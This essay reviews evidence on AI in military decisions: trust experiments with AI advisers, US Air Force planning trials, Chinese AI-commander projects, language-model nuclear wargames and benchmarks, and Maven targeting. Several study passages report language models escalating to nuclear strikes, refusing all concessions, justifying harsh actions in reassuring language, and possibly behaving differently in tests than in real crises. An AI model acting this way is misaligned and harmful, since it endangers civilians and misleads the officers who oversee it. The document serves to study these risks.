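*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports a simulation experiment funded by the Australian Army. In it, 81 trainee officers played a gunner protecting a patrol. Each watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger approached or walked past a member of the patrol. The trainees aimed with a computer mouse and either clicked to shoot or held their fire. Their orders allowed them to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. The experiment recorded their choices rather than their stated trust.

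Some clips had boxes and labels like those that vision software puts on a screen. The labels were right in some clips and wrong in others, and the remaining clips had none. There was no statistically significant difference between the three kinds of clip in how often the trainees chose correctly. Dobos and colleagues conclude that the trainees mostly relied on their own eyes. They also note that their warning that labels could be wrong may have led some trainees to ignore the labels altogether.

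The trainees often misjudged what they saw. In one series of clips, the stranger carried either a rifle or a camera. If the published estimates come from an ordinary logistic model, they imply that trainees chose correctly in about 93 per cent of rifle clips but only about 29 per cent of camera clips, even in the sharper footage. That would mean they usually shot the person with the camera. An accurate label should have been most useful in the camera clips. But the published model estimates one average effect of labels for the whole series, so a benefit confined to those clips might not show up.

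In the other series, about 95 per cent of choices in the sharper footage were right, so labels could improve little. The sample was also small. Even the most precise estimate is compatible with correct labels raising a trainee's chance of choosing correctly from 50 to 60 per cent, which would be a large improvement on a battlefield. The study shows that people can disregard an AI label, but it is too small to rule out an effect of labels.

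### When people cannot check

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, designed a task in which people could not check the advice. Participants saw eight grey images for 0.65 seconds each, half marked as containing enemies and half as containing civilians. They then saw one image again without its mark and had to say from memory whether it contained enemies or civilians. After a robot gave its answer, they answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile.

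The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. The robot introduced itself as fallible, then agreed or disagreed with them at random. Participants never learned whether they had been right.

| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
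| Reversed their decision on whether to kill when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answers that were right when it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

After a disagreement with the robot, the online participants did worse than they would have by tossing a coin. The robot's appearance made little difference. Online, people gave way to a talking humanoid 68 per cent of the time and to a plain machine that displayed its opinion as text 65 per cent.

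Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and the participants did trust worthless advice. But following an adviser who disagrees with you makes sense if you think the adviser is right more often than you are. On a five-point scale, the online participants rated the robot's ability at 3.78 and their own at 2.85. Their mistake was assuming, without evidence, that an unfamiliar machine was good at the task. The experiment does not show whether they would have kept that belief after seeing the robot fail.

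Agreement had a less visible effect. When the robot agreed, people who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, even though the robot agreed and disagreed at random. PLA Daily's warning about sycophantic models concerns the same danger of unwarranted confidence.

### What people say and what they do

Other researchers measure trust with surveys. The Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* describes an October 2023 survey that asked service members at two US war colleges to imagine a war fought with a new AI-enhanced technology and rate their trust in it from 1 to 5. Such ratings can show which features people say they want in a military AI, but they are weak evidence of how people will respond to its advice.

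Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied 62 US military cadets who spent three months working with an adviser in command exercises. The adviser was a robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. The cadets then considered an imaginary war and chose among five ways to divide the deaths between soldiers and civilians. Sacrificing all the soldiers would kill about 6 million people, and sacrificing all the civilians would kill about 4 million. The study found a clear difference between the two groups of cadets.

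Each cadet made a choice, and the adviser then recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Thirty of the 62 cadets changed their choice. The share was 49 per cent with the robot and 48 per cent with the human adviser. When the adviser next recommended minimising civilian deaths instead, 28 of those 30 changed again. About two-thirds of the 62 cadets ended with their original choice.

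Several cadets had written that they distrusted the robot on moral questions, and one explained, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Yet as a group, cadets advised by the robot changed their answers about as much as those advised by a human. Tossell and colleagues had no comparison group that answered three times without advice, so some of the changes may have come from being asked again, although they did follow the direction of the advice.

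The result is a problem for the scheme in which DeWees and colleagues leave values to commanders and probabilities to algorithms, because a machine can still influence a value judgment reserved for a person. The cadets knew how many people each option would kill, so they were choosing almost entirely on values, and about half still changed their choice after one recommendation.

### Why the results conflict

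| Study | Could people check the advice? | Did they answer first? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | Yes, in the easier rounds | Yes | Cadets seldom followed wrong AI advice |
| *Black Box Warfare* | Partly, when they had more detail | No | More approvals for human intelligence |
| Dobos and colleagues | Yes, by watching the scene | No | No clear effect of AI labels |
| Holbrook and colleagues | No | Yes | Most people gave way |
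| Tossell and colleagues | The question had no factual answer | Yes | About half changed their choice |

The results conflict partly because the researchers counted differently. The cadets' 6.5 per cent covers every round with advice, while Holbrook and colleagues' 58 and 67 per cent cover only cases where the advice disagreed with the participant. Random advice contradicts people about half the time, so counting only disagreements would roughly double the West Point rates, to between 13 and 28 per cent for cadets and between 23 and 46 per cent for civilians, depending on which of the article's figures one uses. Both groups still yielded to the advice less often than Holbrook's participants.

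People's ability to check the advice probably explains most of the remaining differences. Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers more often in the harder rounds. In Holbrook's laboratory, people who kept their answers when the robot disagreed had started with an average confidence of 66 out of 100, compared with 49 for those who changed them. Expertise may protect people mainly by giving them something to compare the advice with. An officer who knows aircraft well could therefore reject a wrong label on a plane but still accept a wrong estimate of how many people are inside a building.

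Extra time does not help people who have no evidence to check the machine's advice against. Holbrook's participants had unlimited time to decide once the image reappeared, yet they deferred to the machine more often than people who had ten seconds to study an aircraft. ARI's proposed five-second minimum for a human decision would not have helped them. However, none of these studies varied time alone, so they cannot show how much extra time helps people who do have evidence to examine.

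Having people answer before they see the machine's advice is a plausible safeguard, because it makes them form their own view first. Participants in both the aircraft and the robot experiments answered first, but the two groups behaved very differently. None of these studies randomly assigned some people to answer first and others to see the advice first, so they don't establish whether the order matters.

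The evidence on stakes is also mixed. In the Israeli experiments, the prospect of heavy civilian harm made people more reluctant to act on the AI's intelligence. Holbrook's participants had heard that children might die and still deferred to the robot. This may be because an officer who doubts a proposed strike can refuse it, whereas someone labelling an image must choose between "enemy" and "civilian". Even Holbrook's participants were less willing to change their answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian.

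### Short tests and long campaigns

All these experiments measured people's behavior over short periods. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and the Australian trainees watched about four minutes of video. Tossell's cadets worked with their advisers for three months, but the researchers measured the advisers' influence with a single dilemma at the end. None of the studies tested people at the end of a twelve-hour shift or weeks into a war.

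The experiments also left out most of the organisation around the person, such as a superior demanding more targets. Kahn and colleagues note that if a military ordered its staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors would come from the orders and not from any individual's automation bias. The Israeli findings and the reports of hasty approvals in Gaza could both be true, because an officer who distrusts the software in an experiment might still approve its proposals when commanders want a long list by morning. Another commenter on Schneier on Security wondered whether the participants had been more careful because they knew that researchers were studying them.

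None of these studies tested PLA officers. The closest evidence comes from the urban Chinese adults in Horowitz and Kahn's survey, who faced none of the pressure to agree with superiors that Lim describes.

Kahn and colleagues also could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the software does not prompt them. Participants in the aircraft experiments could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

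The experiments may differ most from real use in how often the machine is wrong. The advice in the aircraft and robot experiments was no better than chance, and an army would soon stop using a system that bad. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A reliable system may therefore make its users less watchful.

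A short experiment is unlikely to show how well people stay alert when mistakes are rare. A person who takes 72 seconds per decision judges 50 proposed targets an hour. If one proposal in 100 were wrong, that person would see a wrong one about every two hours. A test with 12 proposals at that error rate would have an 89 per cent chance of containing no mistakes. To measure alertness, researchers would have to follow the same staff through whole shifts for weeks and hide a few known false targets among hundreds of sound ones.

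## Trials and simulations in which AI plans or commands

In trials, militaries have begun to measure how many mistakes a reviewer has to catch when software draws up plans of attack. Researchers have also had language models play national leaders in simulated crises, partly to find out whether the models tend to choose force.

### The US Air Force's planning sprints

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three short experiments in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. They compared software with battle managers, the staff who direct aircraft during a fight. The software had to produce courses of action, which are plans for a commander to choose from.

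The task in DASH 2, held in July, was to pick the best available aircraft and weapon for a target that someone had already identified. Six company teams and one Air Force team watched crews do this unaided, then had two weeks to build tools. Crews with the tools then competed against crews without them on the speed, number and quality of their plans. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, an official account, that the software responded in less than ten seconds, produced 30 times as many options as the unaided crews, and was about as accurate.

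Major General Robert Claude, who was on the team running the series, was more guarded. He said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that the software wrote ten plans in about eight seconds while people took 16 minutes to write three, but that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle, such as a plan that relies on an infrared-guided weapon on a cloudy day, an example he gave in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*.

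The two accounts are compatible if the crews' own plans were often faulty too. If software errs as often as people do but writes far more plans, it produces far more faulty ones. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 options for about 20 problems in an hour. Henley mentions one case in which 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid. At that rate, 1,800 of 6,000 options would be faulty, and checking all 6,000 at 72 seconds each would take 120 hours.

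A commander given 300 options for one target would look only at the top few, so it matters a lot whether the software ranks a sound plan first. The Air Force has not published how often it does. In the 70 per cent case, a single change to the algorithm would have raised validity above 90 per cent. Software has the advantage that one repair corrects every copy, whereas an air force has to retrain its officers one by one, but someone has to notice the fault first.

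### Ninety-seven per cent against forty-eight

DASH 3, held in September, set broader problems. Participants had to plan an airstrike, reroute aircraft whose base had been damaged, and protect a disabled, drifting Navy ship. Seven development teams again took part, this time with American, Canadian and British operators. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software took under a minute to write plans that accounted for risk, fuel, timing and routes.

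| | Best software | People, typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce plans | Under a minute | About 19 minutes |
| Plans judged viable and tactically valid | 97% | 48% |

The comparison favours the tools because it sets the best of several against the typical human result. If the middle-ranked tool had scored 70 per cent and the best human crew 80, the gap would be 22 points between typical performers and 17 between the best ones, instead of the 49 points in the table. The Air Force has some reason to look at the best tool, since it can copy a program to every headquarters, unlike its best officer. It would still need to test that tool on new problems to make sure that it had not simply suited these ones.

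Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, described other limits in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers deliberately took people outside their normal training and put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants also worked with unclassified approximations of the networks and data they normally use.

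People and software received the same briefing, about 20 pages of instructions and weapons data. The company behind the 97 per cent score had put the data into a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages into something its algorithm could use. Nobody did the equivalent for the human crews. In a war, new information would arrive during the fighting, and somebody would have to prepare that for the software too.

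Many of the people forgot or misremembered parts of the briefing under pressure. Ohlund contrasted them with the software: "The computer does not forget." The trial is therefore decent evidence that software can prevent errors of memory and overload. Those errors are different from human bias. The published results do not measure confirmation bias or anchoring, so they cannot show whether the software reduced either.

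They also leave the cloud problem from DASH 2 unresolved. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so the organisers announced its effects themselves, for example by declaring an airfield closed. A tool that scores 97 per cent under those conditions could still choose the wrong sensor on an overcast day.

A viable plan is one that forces could carry out. For the truck under the trees, that means sending an aircraft with enough fuel and a suitable missile, and getting it there in time. Such a plan could still be a bad idea if the truck carries water, or if bombing it would bring a neighbouring country into the war. *WARBENCH* (2026), a test of language models in military decisions, warns that software rewarded for enemy casualties or captured ground may repeat the old mistake of treating attrition as success.

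Ohlund said that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that writing courses of action is one of 13 steps toward a plan that forces can execute. Major General Luke Cropsey, who oversees the Air Force's battle-management programmes, wants to keep the early uses narrow. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, he argues that operators can check a system's work if they have a good sense of what the answer should look like. Matching one missile to one target probably meets that condition. A plan that coordinates aircraft, satellites and jammers is harder to check by intuition, and people in DASH 3 most needed help with such plans.

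### Two Chinese projects

Chinese military researchers run simulations too, but much less information about them is available in English. In March 2026, Bo Huang and colleagues at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology described an AI agent for battalion headquarters in the Chinese journal *Command Control & Simulation*. The agent combines language models with incoming battlefield reports, picks out the most urgent dangers, and shows commanders what they still need to find out.

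The researchers tested the agent in a simulated amphibious landing with five military experts, who had served an average of 12 years. CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026) reports that the agent let the command team act 43 per cent faster than before, and that it recalled vital information with over 90 per cent accuracy despite electronic jamming. The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation*, which draws on the South China Morning Post, gives the same figures but says the AI made decisions 43 per cent faster than experienced commanders.

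In the first, officers with AI help beat officers without it, and people still made the decisions, whereas in the second a machine beat people. Both accounts describe the speed of decisions, but neither reports whether the decisions were good. The 90 per cent figure concerns information, not tactics, and a system could retrieve nine out of ten important reports along with hundreds of trivial ones that make them hard to find.

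CW Pakistan writes that the PLA has reportedly deployed the agent, while The Defense Post describes a system under test. News accounts of papers in this journal warrant some caution. In January 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that, according to another paper in the journal, a Chinese military laboratory had connected its AI to commercial language models, and shares in the technology company Baidu fell 11.5 per cent in a day. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* disputed the military link. The journal belongs to a research institute of a state-owned shipbuilder, so a paper published there does not show that any PLA battalion uses the system.

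An older project gave software more authority, but only in a laboratory. Chen's South China Morning Post article *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* reported that a team led by Jia Chenxing at the National Defence University's Joint Operations College had built a "virtual commander" that held supreme command in computer wargames involving every branch of the PLA. It has no such role outside the wargames, because only the Communist Party's Central Military Commission can mobilise the PLA.

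A Chinese lab built the virtual commander because the PLA wants to test its plans for conflicts over places such as Taiwan by simulating them many times, and senior commanders are too few and too busy to take part. According to Casawi's *World's First AI Military Commander Developed and Confined in a Chinese Lab*, the virtual commander searches its memory for a similar situation and quickly adapts what worked there, accepting a satisfactory plan rather than looking for the best one. Klein found that experienced firefighters and pilots decide in much the same way.

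Jia's team initially gave the virtual commander a calm personality, so that it avoided impulsive or emotional decisions, but could adjust this. The story contrasts two real Chinese generals, the risk-taking Peng Dehuai and the cautious Lin Biao, to show how much commanders' styles differ. The researchers also limited the virtual commander's memory, so that it discards some knowledge when its memory is full, much as people forget.

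The designers gave the virtual commander some of the human weaknesses that most advocates of military AI want to remove. That makes sense for testing plans, because a good plan shouldn't depend on a commander who never forgets anything. But the virtual commander also learns from its simulated victories and defeats, so it may learn habits that win only under the simulator's rules. The same doubt applies to the PLA's War Skull program. Defense One (2025) noted that the program's second version, from 2020, adapts its strategy to different opponents, but that its value in real combat remains uncertain.

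### Language models as national leaders

In a typical language-model wargame, researchers give a model a written briefing, a role such as president, and a list of possible actions. The model picks one and explains why. A program then works out the result and describes the new situation, and the model chooses again. *IFPV* (2026), a paper on checking AI-written military plans, notes that many such systems concentrate on broad strategy and neglect how weapons and forces physically behave. The DASH trials had nearly the opposite weakness, since they tested whether plans would work and left strategy aside.

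Bias is harder to detect in these games than in an aircraft identification test, because nobody knows the right answer. Researchers therefore compare models with people or with one another, or change a detail of the game and see whether the model's choice changes.

Two studies from 2024 started much of this work. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) put models in charge of invented countries. Most of the models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and a few games ended in nuclear use. Even in neutral scenarios, only GPT-4 de-escalated much. Rivera and colleagues suggested, without testing the idea, that the tendency came from international relations scholarship, which covers escalation more than de-escalation. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US–China wargame, and found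 that the models could be more aggressive and that their choices shifted when the scenario changed. The models in both studies are now several generations old.

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger test of seven models, which used 400 scenarios and swapped the countries in them to produce 66,473 questions. Alibaba's Qwen2 72B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B recommended force most often, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the most restrained. When a question offered three options, the small Llama model chose force about 26 percentage points more often than a larger Llama model from the same family, so a military that approved one version would know little about how the other behaves.

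The clearest sign of bias was that the models' advice differed by country. When the only choice was whether to use force, Qwen2, the small Llama and Gemini 1.5 Pro each recommended it to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model did so for China, India or Russia. The results were much the same in the scenarios that all five countries shared. If Washington and Beijing had used the same model in a crisis, it might have given Washington the more aggressive advice.

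### Twenty-one nuclear crises

The best-known recent games are in Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

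On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender through protests, sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities. Payne gave each action a number, with 0 for a return to the starting positions and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but showed the models only written descriptions.

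| Share of appearances in which the model reached each level | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 or above (limited nuclear strike) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| 850 or above (threat to destroy cities) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| 1,000 (all-out nuclear war) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side reached 450 or above in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting positions, which they chose 45 times. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear threats and strikes.

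Payne describes the 95 per cent figure as tactical nuclear use, but two of the levels above 450 are only threats. If he counted every action at 450 or higher, as the thresholds suggest, the total would also include a model that threatened cities without firing anything. The simulation also added accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the program would replace it with a more extreme one. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened this way, after it had chosen a lesser action.

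GPT-5.2's behavior changed most with the circumstances. It reached 450 only once in six appearances without a deadline and never beat another model, but in eight appearances with a deadline it reached 450 every time and won six. A developer who tested it only in open-ended crises would have thought it very cautious. But the scenarios with deadlines also included threats such as an imminent nuclear attack or the overthrow of the government, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the threats.

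### What the rules rewarded

In Payne's game, a model may escalate because the rules reward it. The side that took the more escalatory action on a turn gained ground, and it gained more when the gap between the two actions was larger. For example, a side that carried out a nuclear test while its opponent mounted a conventional assault would move closer to victory. Threats against cities also counted for much less until a player had used a tactical nuclear weapon, so a player who wanted such threats to count fully had a reason to use one.

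Concessions lose ground under these rules, so a model that never conceded had found a sensible way to win. Its refusal is weak evidence that it would reject a compromise in a crisis where compromise could save the country. The game resembles the prisoner's dilemma in the earlier arguments about delegation.

The briefings pushed in the same direction. One told leaders that an enemy nuclear attack was coming and that success "requires decisive nuclear action". Gemini chose all-out nuclear war in that scenario, the only time a model did so deliberately. Another briefing warned that allies would abandon a leader who backed down.

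Payne replies that the rules cannot explain everything, since models with the same forces and briefings behaved very differently. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the scenario about allies, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were "under consideration", although one of them was slowly losing. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini reached a threat to destroy cities within 16 turns. These differences support Payne's reply, but the overall rate of escalation is as much evidence about the game as about the models. Rerunning the game with rules that rewarded restraint would help to separate the two, as would having people play it, since Payne had no human players for comparison.

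### Answers that change

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, avoided some of these problems by asking models for advice on single decisions, with no points to win. They wrote 151 scenarios using real countries, 76 about crises and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They asked each of eight models every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, or a nuclear threat or attack.

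Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and use together ranged from 8 per cent of answers for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, another Chinese model. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most likely to recommend no escalation (58 per cent) but also the most likely to recommend nuclear use (1.9 per cent), so neither "hawk" nor "dove" describes it well. It also refused to cooperate with arms control 69 per cent of the time.

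The models often disagreed with themselves.

| Crisis questions | All five answers the same | Both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| All models | 43% | 24% |

Meehl's formulas were consistent, giving the same answer whenever they received the same facts, but a language model normally picks its words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Jensen and colleagues used a temperature of 1, which allows a good deal of variation, and shuffled the order of the options each time. If an officer had asked DeepSeek the same question twice, it might have recommended a nuclear threat the first time and a conventional one a minute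 later.

Setting the temperature to zero would remove most of that randomness but would not make the advice sounder. A model almost evenly split between two options would give the slightly likelier one every time, and the officer would never learn that the choice was close. Asking five times and showing all the answers would be more informative. Even complete agreement would not prove the advice right, however, since Gemini was both the most consistent model and the one that most often recommended nuclear use.

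How often the models recommended a nuclear threat or attack depended more on which country they were advising than on alarming language. They did so in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and about 10 per cent for the United States. Adding sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike increased the rate by at most 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues do not call the difference between countries a bias, because countries have different nuclear policies. In a sample of explanations the researchers read, a quarter of those for advice to China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

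The pattern also differs from the 2025 benchmark, in which the United States was among the countries that models most often advised to use force. The new questions concerned nuclear options and were put to newer models, so the two results do not contradict each other. But together they give little support to the idea that language models have a fixed preference for one country. A military would have to measure each model's bias on each kind of decision, and do so again after every update.

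The language a model reasons in can also change its advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had models reason in different languages about a crisis their side was already winning. Claude Sonnet never launched nuclear weapons when it reasoned in French or Japanese, and Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in 13 per cent of cases in Japanese. Switching from English made both models more restrained. In Japanese, Claude's reasoning often mentioned the millions who would die, while Gemini's was that conventional forces were enough. If Chinese has a similar effect, an American and a Chinese headquarters could run the same model on the same facts and get different advice.

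### Mild words and severe actions

A model's stated reasons may be a poor guide to what it recommends. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same briefings and options that students at US universities had received in four crisis exercises. The subjects included Taiwan, the Middle East and the Arctic, and three of the exercises had two rounds.

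In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students between 25 and 54 per cent of the time. In the second, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 per cent. Participants had three to six actions to choose from, so someone choosing at random would have matched the students between 17 and 33 per cent of the time. The models' second-round agreement was therefore about what chance would produce. The students were not senior officials and may have chosen badly, so low agreement does not show that the models were wrong.

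All six models also chose more severe actions in the second round. The students' choices became more severe too, so escalation alone does not distinguish the models from the students. But the models mostly justified their choices by appealing to stability, cooperation and lower risk, and seldom reasoned about an adversary. A busy officer who skimmed such an explanation could mistake a harsh measure for a cautious one.

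### Would a model act this way in a real crisis?

A model may escalate in a war game because its training text is full of games, novels and Cold War strategy in which conflicts escalate. A mistake in a game kills nobody, and the briefing often makes it obvious that the countries are invented, so the same model might give a real government much more careful advice.

Some of the evidence supports this objection. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 450 or above in 86 per cent of its appearances in Payne's games, but its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, never recommended nuclear use in Jensen and colleagues' benchmark. The change of version may explain part of the difference, and the benchmark's questions, which concern real countries and offer no score to win, probably explain some of it.

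The two sets of figures also measure different things. Payne counted whole games, and an average game had about 16 turns with two players, or roughly 31 decisions. If each decision independently carried a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47%.

So a model that looks very restrained in a single answer could still use nuclear weapons in 47 per cent of such games. That leaves a large gap, between 47 and 95 per cent, to be explained by the rules, the briefings and the differences between models. The calculation also suggests that testing single answers can make a model look safer than it would be over a long crisis.

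*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) tested models under more realistic conditions, asking them about the 2026 Middle East conflict as it unfolded and using only the information available at each moment. The models reasoned well about military positions and material limits, but less reliably about politics among several countries. At first they predicted that the fighting would be contained quickly, and later they predicted a longer escalation and exhaustion. However, they were predicting what governments would do rather than advising one, and a model that accurately forecasts restraint can still recommend force when asked to win.

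Multiple-choice questions are also artificial. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of crisis questions, the models chose it 19 per cent of the time. Across all subjects, most of their alternatives resembled a listed option, usually with conditions attached, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. When a model departed from its usual answer, it moved toward restraint or cooperation in eight cases and toward force in four. A staff officer who can ask follow-up questions might therefore get somewhat more moderate advice than the benchmark suggests, though the sample was small.

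The objection also weakens the reassuring results, because a model that acts cautiously in a test may be less cautious in a war. A headquarters would probably describe a real crisis to its software much as it would an exercise, with a summary of the situation, the commander's aims and a list of options. Software that receives only that text may be unable to reliably distinguish the two. If it has learned to play exercises to win, it could treat a real crisis as another exercise.

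## AI targeting systems in combat

Outsiders can't count every answer a model gives in a war, as researchers can in a simulation. They rely mostly on announcements by armed forces and their suppliers, and on what insiders tell reporters. These sources agree fairly well about how quickly US forces now find and strike targets, but they contain very little about how often people reject the software's proposals.

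Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that produced the Maven Smart System, first deployed image-recognition software to a war zone in December 2017. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of a book about the project by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, reports that US special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. During a later raid it detected someone hiding in the bushes whom all the human screeners had missed, but more than half of its detections were still wrong. According to Pentagon data from 2024, cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified about 60 per cent of objects correctly, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 per cent.

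Even with its lower accuracy, the software could correctly identify more vehicles than the analysts. Suppose a day's video shows 1,000 vehicles and the analysts have time to examine 100. They would identify 84 correctly. Software that examined all 1,000 would identify 600 correctly and 400 incorrectly. An army that wants more targets will choose the software, and somebody will then have to catch the 400 mistakes.

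### From a sighting to a strike

Hvylya, relaying a report in *The Economist*, describes roughly how Maven would handle a sighting if an Iranian mentioned on the messaging service Telegram that a missile launcher had passed the house.

1. **Collecting.** The software puts the message on the same map as satellite images, drone video and intercepted signals. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the project, told an interviewer that analysts once spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it, CSIS reports.
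2. **Connecting.** Maven links the message to a satellite's detection of emissions from military radios. If a camera covers the area, a vision model may also mark the vehicle.
3. **Checking.** An analyst accepts or rejects the label. In the target-management software that Palantir (2023) describes, a possible target then moves across a board with columns such as "In Investigation" and "Sent for Approval". Users see only the stages that their role permits, so the analyst who checked the image may not see the rest of the case.
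4. **Matching.** The software recommends a unit and a weapon. The Decoder, citing the *Guardian*, reports that it considers weapon stocks and past performance against similar targets, and also evaluates the legal grounds for a strike. Staff can plan the attack by clicking, dragging and dropping, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.
5. **Approving.** The request goes up the chain of command to someone with the authority to approve it.
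6. **Striking.** A Palantir representative gave Janes an example in which the software sends the target straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot confirms the attack simply by releasing the missile.
7. **Assessing.** Staff watch the result on the same screens and record the damage.

A person can stop a strike when checking the label, when approving the request, or when firing. The person who approves the strike has the most responsibility but often depends on others' earlier work. If the software has also drafted the legal assessment, the approving officer looks for faults in a legal argument instead of making one. Palantir told Janes that the military can choose how far to automate targeting, within legal bounds, so two headquarters using the same product may leave different amounts of the work to people.

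Manson describes an army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared. According to GZERO Media (2026), the targeter could tell little about why the machine had flagged them. This may have been automation bias, but clicking accept repeatedly would also be reasonable if the targets were a column of tanks that anyone could recognise. The story does not include the number of accepted detections that were wrong, which would settle the question.

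A correct detection can also lead to a disputed attack. In 2019, during the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, the Maven software detected a vehicle that American staff had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers driving home. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the US military rejected his claim of harm. If Barakat was telling the truth, people misinterpreted a correct detection.

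### Twenty people in place of two thousand

The best-known measure of Maven's efficiency comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps practised the whole targeting cycle, beginning with simple simulations and ending with live fire at practice targets. Probasco reports that a cell of about 20 people matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 staff that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

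Other writers have overstated this result. Kahn and colleagues describe a hundredfold reduction in the time needed for targeting, but Probasco compared staff numbers. Tech Brew applies the figure of 20 people to the Iran war, although it comes from exercises held years earlier. According to Hvylya, Joe O'Callaghan, the retired colonel who led Maven's development at the corps, claimed a smaller reduction, saying that planning a campaign as large as the Iraq war took a tenth as many people with the system. His figure may be more modest because planning a whole war involves much more than handling urgent targets.

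The exercises are good evidence that Maven saves labour but much weaker evidence that it improves judgment, because the general who championed the project assessed its progress by targeting efficiency. Practice targets also have no civilians living nearby. The published comparison omits how many wrong targets either cell approved.

### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 5,500 by 11 March, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by a US Air Force officer, puts the total at more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. The pace therefore fell from about 1,000 on the first day to about 410 a day over the next eleven days, and then to about 290 a day for the rest of the 38 days.

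The 13,000 figure probably refers to targets, although some accounts call them "strikes". The two totals can differ because a large target can need several strikes. Israel reported more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets, and at that ratio 13,000 American strikes would have hit only about 7,400 targets. Central Command had already announced 7,800 targets by late March, according to *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026).

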